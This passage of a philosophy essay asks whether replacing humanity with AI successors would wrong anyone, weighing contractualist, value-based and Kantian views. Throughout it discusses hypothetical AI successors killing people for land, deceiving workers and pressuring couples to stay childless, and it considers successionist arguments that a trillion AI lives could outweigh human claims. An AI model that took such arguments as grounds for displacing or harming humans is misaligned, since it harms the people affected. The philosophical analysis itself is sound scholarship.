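| Selfish energy policy | one group of humans | 60 |
| Better energy policy | a different group of humans | 90 |
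| Humanity carries on | humans | 60 |
| Replacement | AI persons | 90 |

Contractualists who condemn the selfish policy because 60 is less than 90 have granted that the goodness of successors' lives can count even when no one can object to its loss, which is most of what Shiller needs for his argument. They could still say that existing people would lose far more from replacement than from a change of energy supply, but that is a dispute about how much existing people can be asked to give up. If they refuse to compare the two scores, they have to accept that the selfish policy wrongs nobody, provided that a life at 60 leaves no one with a reasonable complaint.

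### Letting the living object on impartial grounds

Parfit wanted contractualists to be able to condemn the selfish policy, so in *On What Matters* (2011) he proposed dropping the impersonalist restriction, which stops people from rejecting a principle because it would make the world worse. Scanlon defends the restriction, arguing that impersonal reasons are by definition not a form of concern we owe to any individual.

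Parfit replies that a definition cannot settle this. If "wrong" simply means "disallowed by a principle that no one could reasonably reject", then Scanlon's formula is a tautology that people with any moral beliefs could accept. To say something substantial, Scanlon has to claim that acts of this kind are also wrong in other senses, such as that the agent cannot justify them to other people, or deserves blame and has reason to feel remorse. Once he claims that, he can't rule out impersonal reasons by definition, because someone might well deserve blame for making the future much worse.

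Parfit agrees with Scanlon that merely possible people cannot reject principles, so the people who would have lived under the better energy policy cannot object to the selfish one. But people who do exist have what he calls impartial reasons to care how well people's lives go, whoever those people turn out to be. On his view, these reasons would let us reject a principle permitting the selfish policy, because that policy would make things go much worse. Similarly, Ann's neighbour could complain that a thousand good years would go unlived, even though Ben could not complain that nobody built him.

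This change would affect each form of replacement differently. Suppose that, after a catastrophe, an engineer could start Ben's life by pressing a button but declined on a whim. She would probably act wrongly, because other survivors could reject a principle that let her decline, and she could say almost nothing in its favour.

Under Parfit's proposal, the unborn generations and the lost civilization that Finneron-Burns set aside would count again if everyone chose not to have children. It might then be wrong for humanity to die out and leave nobody behind, even if every living person agreed to it. But if good AI successors were ready to take over, the same impartial reasons would favour replacement, and people could object to a principle that let humans keep the Earth. Defenders of humanity who welcome the proposal because it could make extinction wrong should therefore be wary of it. A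 couple who wanted a human child would still have a strong personal objection to giving up that hope, but it would now have to be weighed against the well-being of everyone who might live instead.

Replacement by killing is the most worrying case. Parfit insists that personal objections would keep their force. I could still reject a principle that placed a great burden on me to give small benefits to many other people, even if those benefits made the outcome better. But this gives Ann little reassurance, because a thousand years of happy life is not a small benefit.

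Ann has more to fear if contractualists also drop the individualist restriction, as Parfit recommends. He imagines that Jack and many other people will all die at 30 unless doctors help them. The doctors can give either 40 more years to Jack alone or five more years to Jack and each of the others. Comparing people one at a time, as Scanlon did in 1998, favours giving Jack the 40 years, even if there are a million others. Parfit thinks this is clearly false, and it is hard to disagree. Yet if people may object both on behalf of groups and on impartial grounds, somebody could cite a trillion successors' lives against Ann's 40 years.

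Parfit would give Ann some protection through what he calls the Contractualist Priority View, on which people have stronger claims the worse off they are. She would be very badly off if she died now, compared with a successor who lives for a thousand years. Her claim might therefore outweigh a few such lives, or even a few thousand. But if the extra weight of her claim is finite, a large enough population of successors will outweigh it.

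### Scanlon's reply

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Scanlon replied in 2011 that his theory would become much more demanding without the two restrictions. It is already quite demanding with them, since Scanlon accepts a Rescue Principle, under which it is wrong not to prevent something very bad from happening to someone if we can do so at a slight or even moderate sacrifice. Elizabeth Ashford has argued that the same reasoning supports a more stringent principle, which might require people to give away most of their income and much of their spare time.

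Both principles apply when something very bad would otherwise happen to someone. If everyone were safe and well fed, the principles would require nothing of us. An impartial reason to create good lives has no such limit. After giving up one valley to AI persons, humans would have just as good a reason to give up the next, because it too could support better lives than theirs. Scanlon's reply is therefore especially relevant to replacement, although he was answering Parfit's general proposal and not a successionist.

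Parfit could answer that morality may simply be demanding. Scanlon himself said in 2025 that we should consider both the burden a principle puts on those who must make sacrifices and whether those who would have benefited could accept their fate if nobody made them. This is a powerful reason to accept heavy duties to starving people. But if AI persons are never built, nobody suffers that fate, so their potential makers have a better case for saying that the demand is too high.

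The reply does not apply where no one has to sacrifice anything, as with the engineer and the button. It also does not explain what is wrong with the selfish energy policy, which people could avoid with a modest sacrifice. Contractualists can still keep their test and say that the living have strong impartial reasons to choose the better policy, but that these reasons belong to some other part of ethics. They would then be criticising the selfish policy without claiming that it wrongs anyone. That concession seems reasonable if it prevents a trillion possible lives from outweighing Ann's objection, but someone who is certain that the selfish policy wrongs future people will not want to make it.

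### The value of humanity itself

Parfit's impartial reasons are about how well lives go, so they favour whoever would live best. In *On the survival of humanity* (2017), Frick compares two explanations of why we should ensure that humanity survives. One is that we have reason to maximise the number of happy lives ever lived. The other is that humanity has final value, meaning that it is valuable for its own sake, and that sustaining it is the appropriate response to that value.

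These explanations have very different implications for AI. If we want as many happy lives as possible, AI persons can provide them at least as well as humans can. But if we value something for its own sake, a better replacement may not make up for losing it. People who love the Welsh language want others to go on speaking it, but they need not want it to have as many speakers as possible, and they would not be much comforted to hear that a more expressive language was going to replace it.

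Frick also discusses the intuition of neutrality, the idea that adding a person with a good life makes the world neither better nor worse. This seems to help opponents of replacement, because the happiness of a trillion successors would not count in its favour. The philosopher John Broome's greediness objection is that such neutral additions can cancel out harms. Suppose replacement makes existing humans worse off and also adds a trillion happy AI persons. Something bad combined with something neutral should be bad overall. But if neutrality means that we cannot rank worlds with different populations, we cannot say that this world is worse than the one without successors. Contractualists avoid this problem, because Ann can object to what she would lose without ranking the two worlds.

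If humans have final value because they can reason, make art and care about one another, then AI successors with the same abilities would have it too. Much of what humans have made could also continue, such as mathematics or a tradition of string quartets.

But we often value a particular thing and not just its qualities. G. A. Cohen, whose essay on conservatism Frick cites, argued that we have reason to keep existing valuable things even when we could replace them with better ones. A museum should not destroy a good painting to reuse the canvas for a slightly better one. If this is true of humanity, it answers a challenge from Shiller, who doubts that sceptics can name anything valuable in us that AI persons would have to lack. The obvious candidate is our natural origin, but he thinks treating that as a chief virtue would be ad hoc. On Cohen's view, sceptics don't need to name anything,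 because there would be a reason to keep the humanity that is already here even if AI persons matched us in every respect.

This is a reason against human extinction, but a much weaker one against displacement. Shiller discusses the related idea that humans add to the world's diversity. He answers that AI persons could be far more varied than we are, and that humans have done enormous damage to natural diversity. He would also keep a token number of people in small communities. If humanity's final value does not grow with its population, a few hundred thousand people on an island might preserve that value while AI persons took everything else.

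The argument for keeping valuable things that already exist favours humanity only over successors whom nobody has built yet. After a few centuries, AI persons might have a history, a literature and customs of their own, which would also be worth preserving for their own sake. Humans could not then justify destroying that civilization to take back the Earth by claiming that they were protecting something irreplaceable.

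### When wronging people and making things worse come apart

Scanlon cannot include the final value of humanity in his test, but he doesn't deny that such values exist. As Parfit points out, Scanlon accepts that one outcome can be impersonally better than another, and that this can give us strong reasons to act, as the pain of animals does. A contractualist can therefore judge separately whether replacement would wrong anyone and whether it would be good.

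Suppose AI successors kill eight billion humans in their sleep, and a trillion AI persons then live happily for a thousand years each. On Shiller's way of valuing the future, this may make the world much better, but the successors have still wronged every person they killed. Parfit notes that if Scanlon kept the impersonalist restriction, he might allow that acts which are wrong in the contractualist sense can be justified when they prevent things from going much worse. Successionists might hope to use this exception. It is most plausible when the alternative is terrible suffering, such as when breaking a promise would save thousands of people from torture, and much less plausible when the alternative is that people go on living decent human lives and some happier beings never exist.

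The conflict could also last a very long time. Handfield, in *A good exit*, argues that human extinction would be worst for the last generation, whose projects would end too soon. The universe will not stay habitable for ever, so some generation must suffer this. James Lenman concluded that, from an impersonal standpoint, it makes no obvious difference which one does. But Handfield points out that each generation would benefit from putting extinction off, while nobody would benefit personally from bringing it forward, because the later generation that would have been last would never exist. He expects impartial reasons to favour ending the species eventually, which could leave our descendants with a tragic choice.

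People asked to make way for AI could be in the same position. Every generation would have a personal reason to delay replacement by another century, and the AI persons who might have lived in that century could never object, because they would never exist. If Shiller is right about how good their lives would be, each delay would be a great loss, but no generation would wrong anyone by choosing it.

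Replacement could also be a terrible loss without wronging anyone. Suppose people freely stop having children because they believe, on good evidence, that their AI successors are conscious. The last humans die content, and the successors turn out to feel nothing. Nobody has broken a promise or taken anything from anyone, and no one remains who could regret the mistake. A contractualist who foresaw this danger could argue for more research into consciousness, or offer to help raise other people's children, but she could not tell a couple who had decided against having a child that they were wronging someone.

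## Using present people merely as a means to create successors

Someone who would lose very little from being replaced might still object that others had used her to bring it about. Elon Musk's phrase "biological bootloader" is open to this objection because a bootloader's only purpose is to start another system. The usual source for the objection is Immanuel Kant's *Groundwork of the Metaphysics of Morals* (1785), whose Formula of Humanity requires us to use humanity, in ourselves and in everyone else, "always at the same time as an end, never merely as a means".

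The word "merely" is important because people often use one another without doing anything wrong. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Treating Persons as Means* gives the example of a restaurant, where waiters use customers to earn tips and customers use waiters to get a meal. Kant's example of using someone merely as a means is a man who borrows money and promises to repay it, knowing that he never will. Kant says the lender cannot possibly agree to this treatment or share the borrower's end.

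Kant thought that no benefit could justify using someone merely as a means. A surgeon may not cut up an unwilling patient to save five others. If replacement involved treating living people this way, creating a trillion happy successors would not justify it. But Kant explained the idea in only a few lines, and philosophers disagree about what it covers.

### Four accounts of "merely as a means"

Onora O'Neill holds that you use someone merely as a means if she cannot consent to what you do, and that she can consent only if she could stop you by refusing. A mugger's victim cannot stop him this way, and neither can a lender deceived by a false promise of repayment, who doesn't know what there is to refuse. Christine Korsgaard argues that the act itself makes consent impossible, since a lender who saw through a false promise could no longer accept it as a promise. Kleingeld, in *How to Use Someone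 ‘Merely as a Means’* (2020), objects that Korsgaard's test doesn't count organ theft as using someone merely as a means. A radical altruist could agree to give up his organs, so nothing in the act makes consent impossible, even if the actual victim wants to live.

On Kleingeld's own account, whether you use someone merely as a means depends on how you reason. You do so if you use her for your ends without making this conditional, as a matter of moral principle, on her genuine consent to serving that purpose in that way. Kleingeld imagines a genocidal dictator who performs dangerous medical experiments on prisoners. One prisoner, a utilitarian, sincerely agrees because the results will help so many people. The dictator laughs at his consent and would have gone ahead without it, so she uses him merely as a means, as she does the others.

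Samuel Kerstein also considers whether the person being used could share the user's immediate end. He draws on Kant's idea that it is irrational to pursue an end while willing something that would make it unattainable. A healthy patient who wants to attend his daughter's wedding, and won't give up that hope, cannot share a surgeon's end of removing his heart. By itself this test seems to rule out fair competition, because a tennis player who wants the title cannot share her opponent's end of winning it. But it helps explain why harmless deception can be acceptable. If you lie to your sister-in-law to keep your wife's birthday party a surprise, she cannot consent to her part in the plan, but she can share your end.

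Kerstein therefore combines the two tests, though Papadaki's *Treating Others Merely as Means* (2016) defends the simpler versions against his criticisms. Kerstein also thinks that other moral reasons can outweigh the prohibition. Successionists could then argue that a trillion good lives outweigh it, an argument Kant would not have allowed.

Parfit takes "merely" more literally. On his rough definition, we use someone merely as a means if we use her and regard her as a mere tool, ignoring her well-being and her moral claims. A gangster might regard the barista who sells him coffee as a mere tool, but he does nothing wrong by buying the coffee, so on this definition his fault lies in his attitude.

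Parfit also reads Kant as condemning any treatment to which a person could not *rationally* consent. That principle gives people little protection from replacement. Parfit thinks a man on a footbridge could rationally consent to being pushed in front of a runaway trolley to save five strangers, so Ann could presumably rationally consent to die for a trillion good lives. Kleingeld answers that Kant never permits killing or robbing people on the ground that they could have agreed to it.

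None of these philosophers was writing about AI successors. Applied to four groups of people whom replacement might affect, their accounts give these answers to whether someone uses them merely as a means:

| | O'Neill | Kleingeld | Kerstein | Parfit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Engineers who know the aim and can refuse | no | no, if the firm would respect a refusal on principle | no | only if the firm sees them as tools |
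| Writers who never learn the aim | yes | yes, if using their work is using them | only if they could not share the immediate end | only if the firm sees them as tools |
| People killed for their land | no, they are not used | only through the land they own | no, they are not used | no, they are not used |
| Couples whom false warnings put off having children | yes | yes | only if they could not share the immediate end | only if the planners see them as tools |

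### Engineers and writers

A firm seems to treat engineers fairly if it hires them to build successors, tells them what they are building and lets them refuse. Kleingeld's account is the most demanding here. It implies that the firm still uses the engineers merely as a means if it would have forced them to work had the law allowed it. This applies even to engineers who believe in the project and would have worked for nothing.

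Need can also undermine consent. In a later reply to critics, *Agents, Actions, and Mere Means*, Kleingeld (2024) considers people who work in sweatshops because they have no other way to live. She would argue that their consent is not genuine, though she recognises that this is debatable. An engineer who helps build successors because AI has already destroyed every other job she could do might be in a similar position.

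Even the engineers' genuine consent covers only the firm's use of them. They cannot consent for the people the successors would displace. Kleingeld adds that it is wrong to ask people to agree to something they already have a duty to refuse, such as helping with a fraud. If the firm planned to kill people, the engineers' willingness would not reduce the firm's guilt.

The firm would also need a lot of human writing, and most of the writers would never hear about its plans. Using someone's work may not be a way of using *her*. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy leaves this question open for blood samples and social media records. Kleingeld thinks a thief who takes someone's bag uses its owner merely as a means, because our property, like our bodies, is closely connected to us. A novel is surely connected to its author at least as closely as a bag is to its owner, though this is harder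 to believe of one person's clicks among billions.

If the firm does use the novelist, her decision to publish doesn't give it the consent it needs. She agreed to let people read her book, not to let a firm use it to build her replacement. According to *How to Treat Persons* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, Kerstein sees a similar moral danger when researchers use donated biological specimens for purposes the donors did not intend.

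But using people without their consent can be harmless. Suppose lost hikers secretly follow a stranger down a mountain because they are too embarrassed to ask for help. They use his knowledge without his agreement, yet he seems to have no grounds for complaint. He still gets home as planned, though, whereas the novelist may lose her readers, and eventually her place in the world, to something her own book helped to create.

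Kerstein's test has a loophole here because it covers only the firm's immediate end. The novelist might happily share the end of building a machine that writes good English, even if she would be horrified by the firm's further aim of replacing people. Kleingeld's account avoids this problem if the firm is already working towards replacement, because the novelist would have to know which end her work was serving.

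If the firm pays a worker to label medical images, and she believes she is helping to build a tool for hospitals, she is much closer to Kant's lender. She has agreed to something, but not to what the firm is really doing.

The firm might also be mistaken about whether it has consent. Kleingeld imagines a careful medical researcher who believes she has a volunteer's consent but has actually been dealing with the volunteer's identical twin. The researcher does not use the volunteer merely as a means, because she made consent a condition and was deceived. By the same reasoning, a firm could be innocent if it had carefully checked writers' permissions that a data broker had forged, but not if it had chosen not to check.

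### Killing people who are in the way

Those who kill people to replace them might not be using their victims at all, even though such killing may seem the clearest violation of Kant's formula. Suppose successors kill a million people for their land and energy. The plan would have worked just as well, and with less trouble, if nobody had lived there. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes an usher who pushes a spectator aside to reach a child about to fall from a balcony. Some would say the usher treats the spectator as an obstacle but does not use her, because the usher does not need her to be there.

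*Actions, intentions, and consequences* (Quinn, 1989) distinguishes between exploiting people and removing them. Successors would exploit humans by working them to death in mines, because their plan would require miners. They would remove humans by killing them to clear the land. Quinn called both direct agency, because the successors would intend to affect people in a way that harmed them. Their agency would be indirect if their power stations overheated the planet and people died as a side effect.

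Quinn thought that direct harm is harder to justify than indirect harm, and suggested that fatal exploitation may be harder to justify than fatal removal. His reason was that people who exploit others act as if their victims were available for their purposes, or, as *A Problem for the Doctrine of Double Effect* (Reibetanz, 1998) puts it, see their victims simply as tools. But according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doctrine of Double Effect*, Quinn did not think direct harm was absolutely forbidden, only that it needed a larger benefit to justify it. Successionists believe that the benefit of replacement would be enormous.

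Quinn defined direct agency broadly to block an evasion that McMahan (1994) explains in *Revising the Doctrine of Double Effect* with the case of a terror bomber. The bomber wants to frighten a government into surrendering. Strictly, he only needs civilians to *appear* dead until it does, so he could claim that he never intended their deaths. Successors could similarly claim that they only wanted people off the land. On Quinn's definition, their agency is still direct if they intended to do something to those people and what they intended killed them.

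The people on the land can therefore suffer a terrible wrong without anyone having used them. Kleingeld accepts this kind of result. If you let a stranger drown because you cannot be bothered to help, you don't use her, but you still fail to treat her as an end. *The Use of the Formula of Humanity* objects to Kleingeld's reading that Kant's formula literally concerns how we *use* humanity, so the half about ends would also apply only to people we are using. We would then have no positive duties under the formula to anyone else. Kleingeld allows that "treating" may be a better word than "using" for the attitude we owe to people as ends. A change like this seems necessary, because it would be absurd for the formula to protect the miners but not people whom successors shot for their fields.

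Kleingeld's view about property leads to another odd result. If a farmer and her tenant both die when successors take over her field, the successors use the farmer through what she owns. They do not wrong the tenant in this way, because he owns nothing. Yet his complaint is surely as strong as hers. A contractualist can treat the two alike, since each loses the rest of their life.

Successors could also get the land by withholding help. McMahan imagines a passer-by who finds an accident victim and could save his life at a one-in-ten-thousand risk of catching a fatal disease. She is willing to take the risk, but when she sees his organ donor's card, she lets him die so that two friends can have the transplants they need. Another passer-by leaves only because of the risk. Quinn's principle applies only to acts that would violate somebody's rights whatever the intention, so if the victim has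 no right to a risky rescue, Quinn cannot say that the first passer-by acts worse than the second.

McMahan thinks she does, and revises the principle so that intending something you believe will seriously harm a person can be enough. On his version, successors who withheld a cure for a plague because they wanted the survivors' land would be open to a special objection. They could not defend themselves by saying that the plague would have ended humanity anyway, since they chose not to stop it.

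### Pressing people not to have children

A government that secretly sterilised everyone to make room for successors would be removing future competitors for land. It would not need to use the people it sterilised, though they would have other strong objections. A campaign of persuasion is different because it works through people's own decisions. If a ministry falsely warned that any child born now would have a miserable life, it would be using couples' concern for their future children to stop them from having any.

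Money can pressure people even when nobody lies. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a rich man offers to pay for a poor mother's children to attend excellent schools if she becomes his slave. She understands the bargain, and he does not threaten to make her worse off. Many people would still say that he uses her merely as a means. A programme that paid poor children's school fees only if their parents agreed to sterilisation would be open to a similar objection, because the parents could not refuse the money as easily as rich couples could.

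Successionists might reply that pressing people to do their duty is not wrong. In McMahan's example, summoning someone for jury service deliberately restricts her freedom but does not wrong her, because serving is her duty. However, successionists would first have to show that people have a duty to make way for AI, a question even Shiller leaves open.

Suppose the ministry threatens to fire a couple unless they remain childless, but they had already decided not to have children and think the threat is a joke. Their decision is free and unaffected by the threat. On Kleingeld's account, the ministry might still be using them merely as a means, because it did not care whether they consented. Others would say that the ministry showed a bad attitude but did not wrong the couple.

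### Whether the planners' aim matters

Scanlon argued in *Moral Dimensions* (2008) that an agent's intention usually does not settle whether an act is permissible. Someone deciding what to do needs to consider the reasons for and against each option, and her own motives are not normally among them. Her motives matter when other people judge how she decided, and can change what the act means to those it affects.

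Suppose two countries are running out of water, and both introduce the same tax on large families. One finance minister wants to save water, while the other wants to make room for AI successors and uses the shortage as an excuse. If the shortage justifies the tax, it does so in both countries. People in the second country have good reason to distrust their minister, who may well keep the tax after the shortage ends, but Scanlon would not say that her motive makes the tax itself impermissible.

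This approach also avoids the question of whether successors who kill people for land are using them. For a contractualist, the victims' objection is equally strong whether the killers regarded them as tools or as obstacles.

McMahan has a case that seems to favour giving intention more weight. A nephew asks his rich uncle to go out in a storm and close the car windows, although there is a one-in-a-million chance that lightning will strike him. In one version, the nephew only wants to keep the car dry. In the other, he hopes the lightning will kill his uncle so that he can inherit. The request and the risk are the same in both, but McMahan thinks the nephew's intention completely changes the morality of what he does. Scanlon could answer that the second nephew is a much worse person, but that his request is as permissible as the first nephew's.

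Kleingeld can accept part of Scanlon's view because she distinguishes the outward act from the principle behind it. Kant's example is a shopkeeper who charges children a fair price only because honesty is good for business. He does what duty requires for a bad reason. On this view, duty may require the second minister's tax, but it is still impermissible for her to act on the reasoning that led her to it. Kleingeld and Scanlon disagree partly about what "permissible" should describe.

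Kleingeld also holds that some acts are forbidden whatever the motive, because nobody could perform them without using someone merely as a means. Deceiving the workers who label images is one such act, even if the firm believes its successors will end all suffering. Scanlon would probably condemn the deception too, since the workers could reasonably reject a principle that let employers lie to them about what they were building. But Kantians have an extra objection to planners whose policies are harmless, because these planners never thought they needed anyone's consent.

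### Kant on generations that work for later ones

Successionists might try to claim Kant's support by citing "Idea for a Universal History", an essay he published a year before the *Groundwork*. In its third proposition, he says that nature has willed humans to achieve everything beyond mere animal life through their own reason. He finds it strange that earlier generations seem to toil only for the sake of later ones. He compares them to people working, without meaning to, on a building that only the last generation will have the good fortune to live in. Yet he considers this unavoidable if a species of mortal, rational beings is to develop its abilities fully.

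Kant is describing an effect that nobody planned, even if it is easy to imagine AI persons as the final occupants of the building. A medieval farmer who cleared a forest was trying to feed her family. People who ate bread from the same field centuries later benefited from her work without using her, and the fact that they would one day exist did not mean that anyone else was using her. The passage therefore does not entitle anyone to make one generation toil for another. A government that worked people to exhaustion today so that successors could flourish in 2200 would need the workers' consent, as would anyone else who wants to use people.

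Kant was also explaining how *human* abilities could develop over many lifetimes, and he assumed that the human species would continue. If AI persons took over, they might develop impressive abilities of their own, but human abilities would stop developing. Someone who regards AI as a continuation of human culture could dispute this. She might also find in Kant's essay a good reason to devote her own life to building successors, but the essay gives her no right to devote other people's lives to it.

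### Why persons are not exchangeable

In the Formula of Humanity, as Kleingeld explains, "humanity" means the capacity to act on rational principles and to set ends independently of inclination, not the human species. Kant thought morality applied to all rational beings, and in the same essay on history he wondered about the inhabitants of other planets. AI persons who could reason and choose their own ends would have humanity in this sense, so it would be wrong to use them merely as a means too. Kleingeld notes that a slaveholder who lets his slaves rest at midday still uses them merely as a means, because he alone decides when they may rest. Likewise, the firm that built Dora could not defend her servitude by pointing to her comfortable working hours.

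A standard based on rational capacity is easy to misuse, as Kant's own record shows. According to Kleingeld, Kant defended the enslavement of indigenous Americans and sub-Saharan Africans while he was writing the *Groundwork*, citing supposed deficits in their capacity for thought and action. She thinks he probably gave up this racial hierarchy in the mid-1790s. Humans could use the same kind of excuse to exploit AI persons, and highly intelligent AI persons could use it to exploit humans.

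Kant says in the *Groundwork* that everything has either a price or a dignity. A thing with a price can be replaced by an equivalent, but what has dignity is above all price and has no equivalent. On this view, humans and their successors are not interchangeable, even if both have humanity in Kant's sense. A translator's skill has a price, so an AI that translates faster and better can replace her at work. But she herself has dignity, so even a more capable AI is not her equivalent as a person.

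Dignity also differs from value that gives us a reason to produce more of something. Most of our ends are things we try to bring about, such as a finished bridge. Kant says a person is a different kind of end, one that already exists and that we must never act against. To respect Ann as an end is to refrain from killing or deceiving her and to take her aims seriously. It does not involve trying to create as many rational beings as possible. The engineers could not make up for killing Ann by building Ben, just as a man who killed one child could not make up for it by having two more.

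Anyone who thinks it would be good to create a trillion AI persons needs some reason other than dignity. Kant regards dignity as a value above all price, so a successionist may find it strange that it gives us no reason to create persons. Kant does say that we should promote humanity as an end, and not just avoid misusing it. But his example of someone who fails to do so is a man who refuses to help others in need, and those people already exist.

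The same is true of anyone who thinks humans must carry on. Dignity belongs to each person, not to the species, so a couple who decide against having children have not failed to respect anyone. Frick's view that humanity as a whole is valuable for its own sake may give them a reason to want other people to have children, but Kant's formula does not. Dignity also does not decide whether Ann or Ben should get the electricity once both exist, because neither has an equivalent.

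### What it would mean for humanity to survive

Outside Kant's theory, people use the word "humanity" in several ways. Finneron-Burns, in *‘Humanity’*, compares defining it as all living members of *Homo sapiens* with defining it by what humans can do, such as reason, create culture and flourish. She prefers a definition that requires both human bodies and these abilities. The three definitions give different answers in her examples:

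| What happens | Living humans | Reason, culture and flourishing | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| A few survivors of a catastrophe can never rebuild | humanity survives | humanity ends | humanity ends |
| A virus destroys everyone's ability to reason | humanity survives | humanity ends | humanity ends |
| Everyone lives a wretched life | humanity survives | humanity ends | humanity ends |
| Flourishing AI beings replace all humans | humanity ends | humanity survives | humanity ends |

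Nick Bostrom, a philosopher who studies threats to humanity's future, defines humanity as intelligent life that originated on Earth. Toby Ord, who works on the same subject, says his use of the word should include any new kinds of moral agents we create. On either definition, humanity could survive even if AI replaced humans. Finneron-Burns suspects that thinkers like these care about what humans can do rather than about humans themselves.

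She accepts that people who disagree with them need to explain why human bodies matter. Her answer draws on a distinction from the philosopher Bernard Williams. It may make no difference from the point of view of the cosmos whether humans or machines write the symphonies, but it can matter *to us*, because we feel kinship with our own kind. She concludes that it would be no better for intelligent life to continue without humans than for humans simply to die out. Many people will find this too strong, especially those whose work AI persons could carry on.

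How we define "humanity" does not settle whether replacement would wrong anyone. Successors who killed eight billion people would wrong them even if "humanity" survived on Bostrom's definition. If people freely stopped having children, humanity would end on Finneron-Burns's definition, but her earlier argument implies that this need not wrong anyone.

Finneron-Burns also points out that the good of humanity can conflict with the good of individual humans. She compares humanity to a forest, which lasts only if new trees replace those that die. People who want humanity to last must therefore want someone to keep having children. Suppose hardly anyone chose to, and a government forced women to give birth so that AI would not replace our species. Its plan would depend on using their bodies, so under Quinn's distinction it would be exploiting them. A government that sterilised people to make room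 for successors would instead be removing an obstacle. Kant's prohibition therefore applies even more directly to forced births than to forced sterility.
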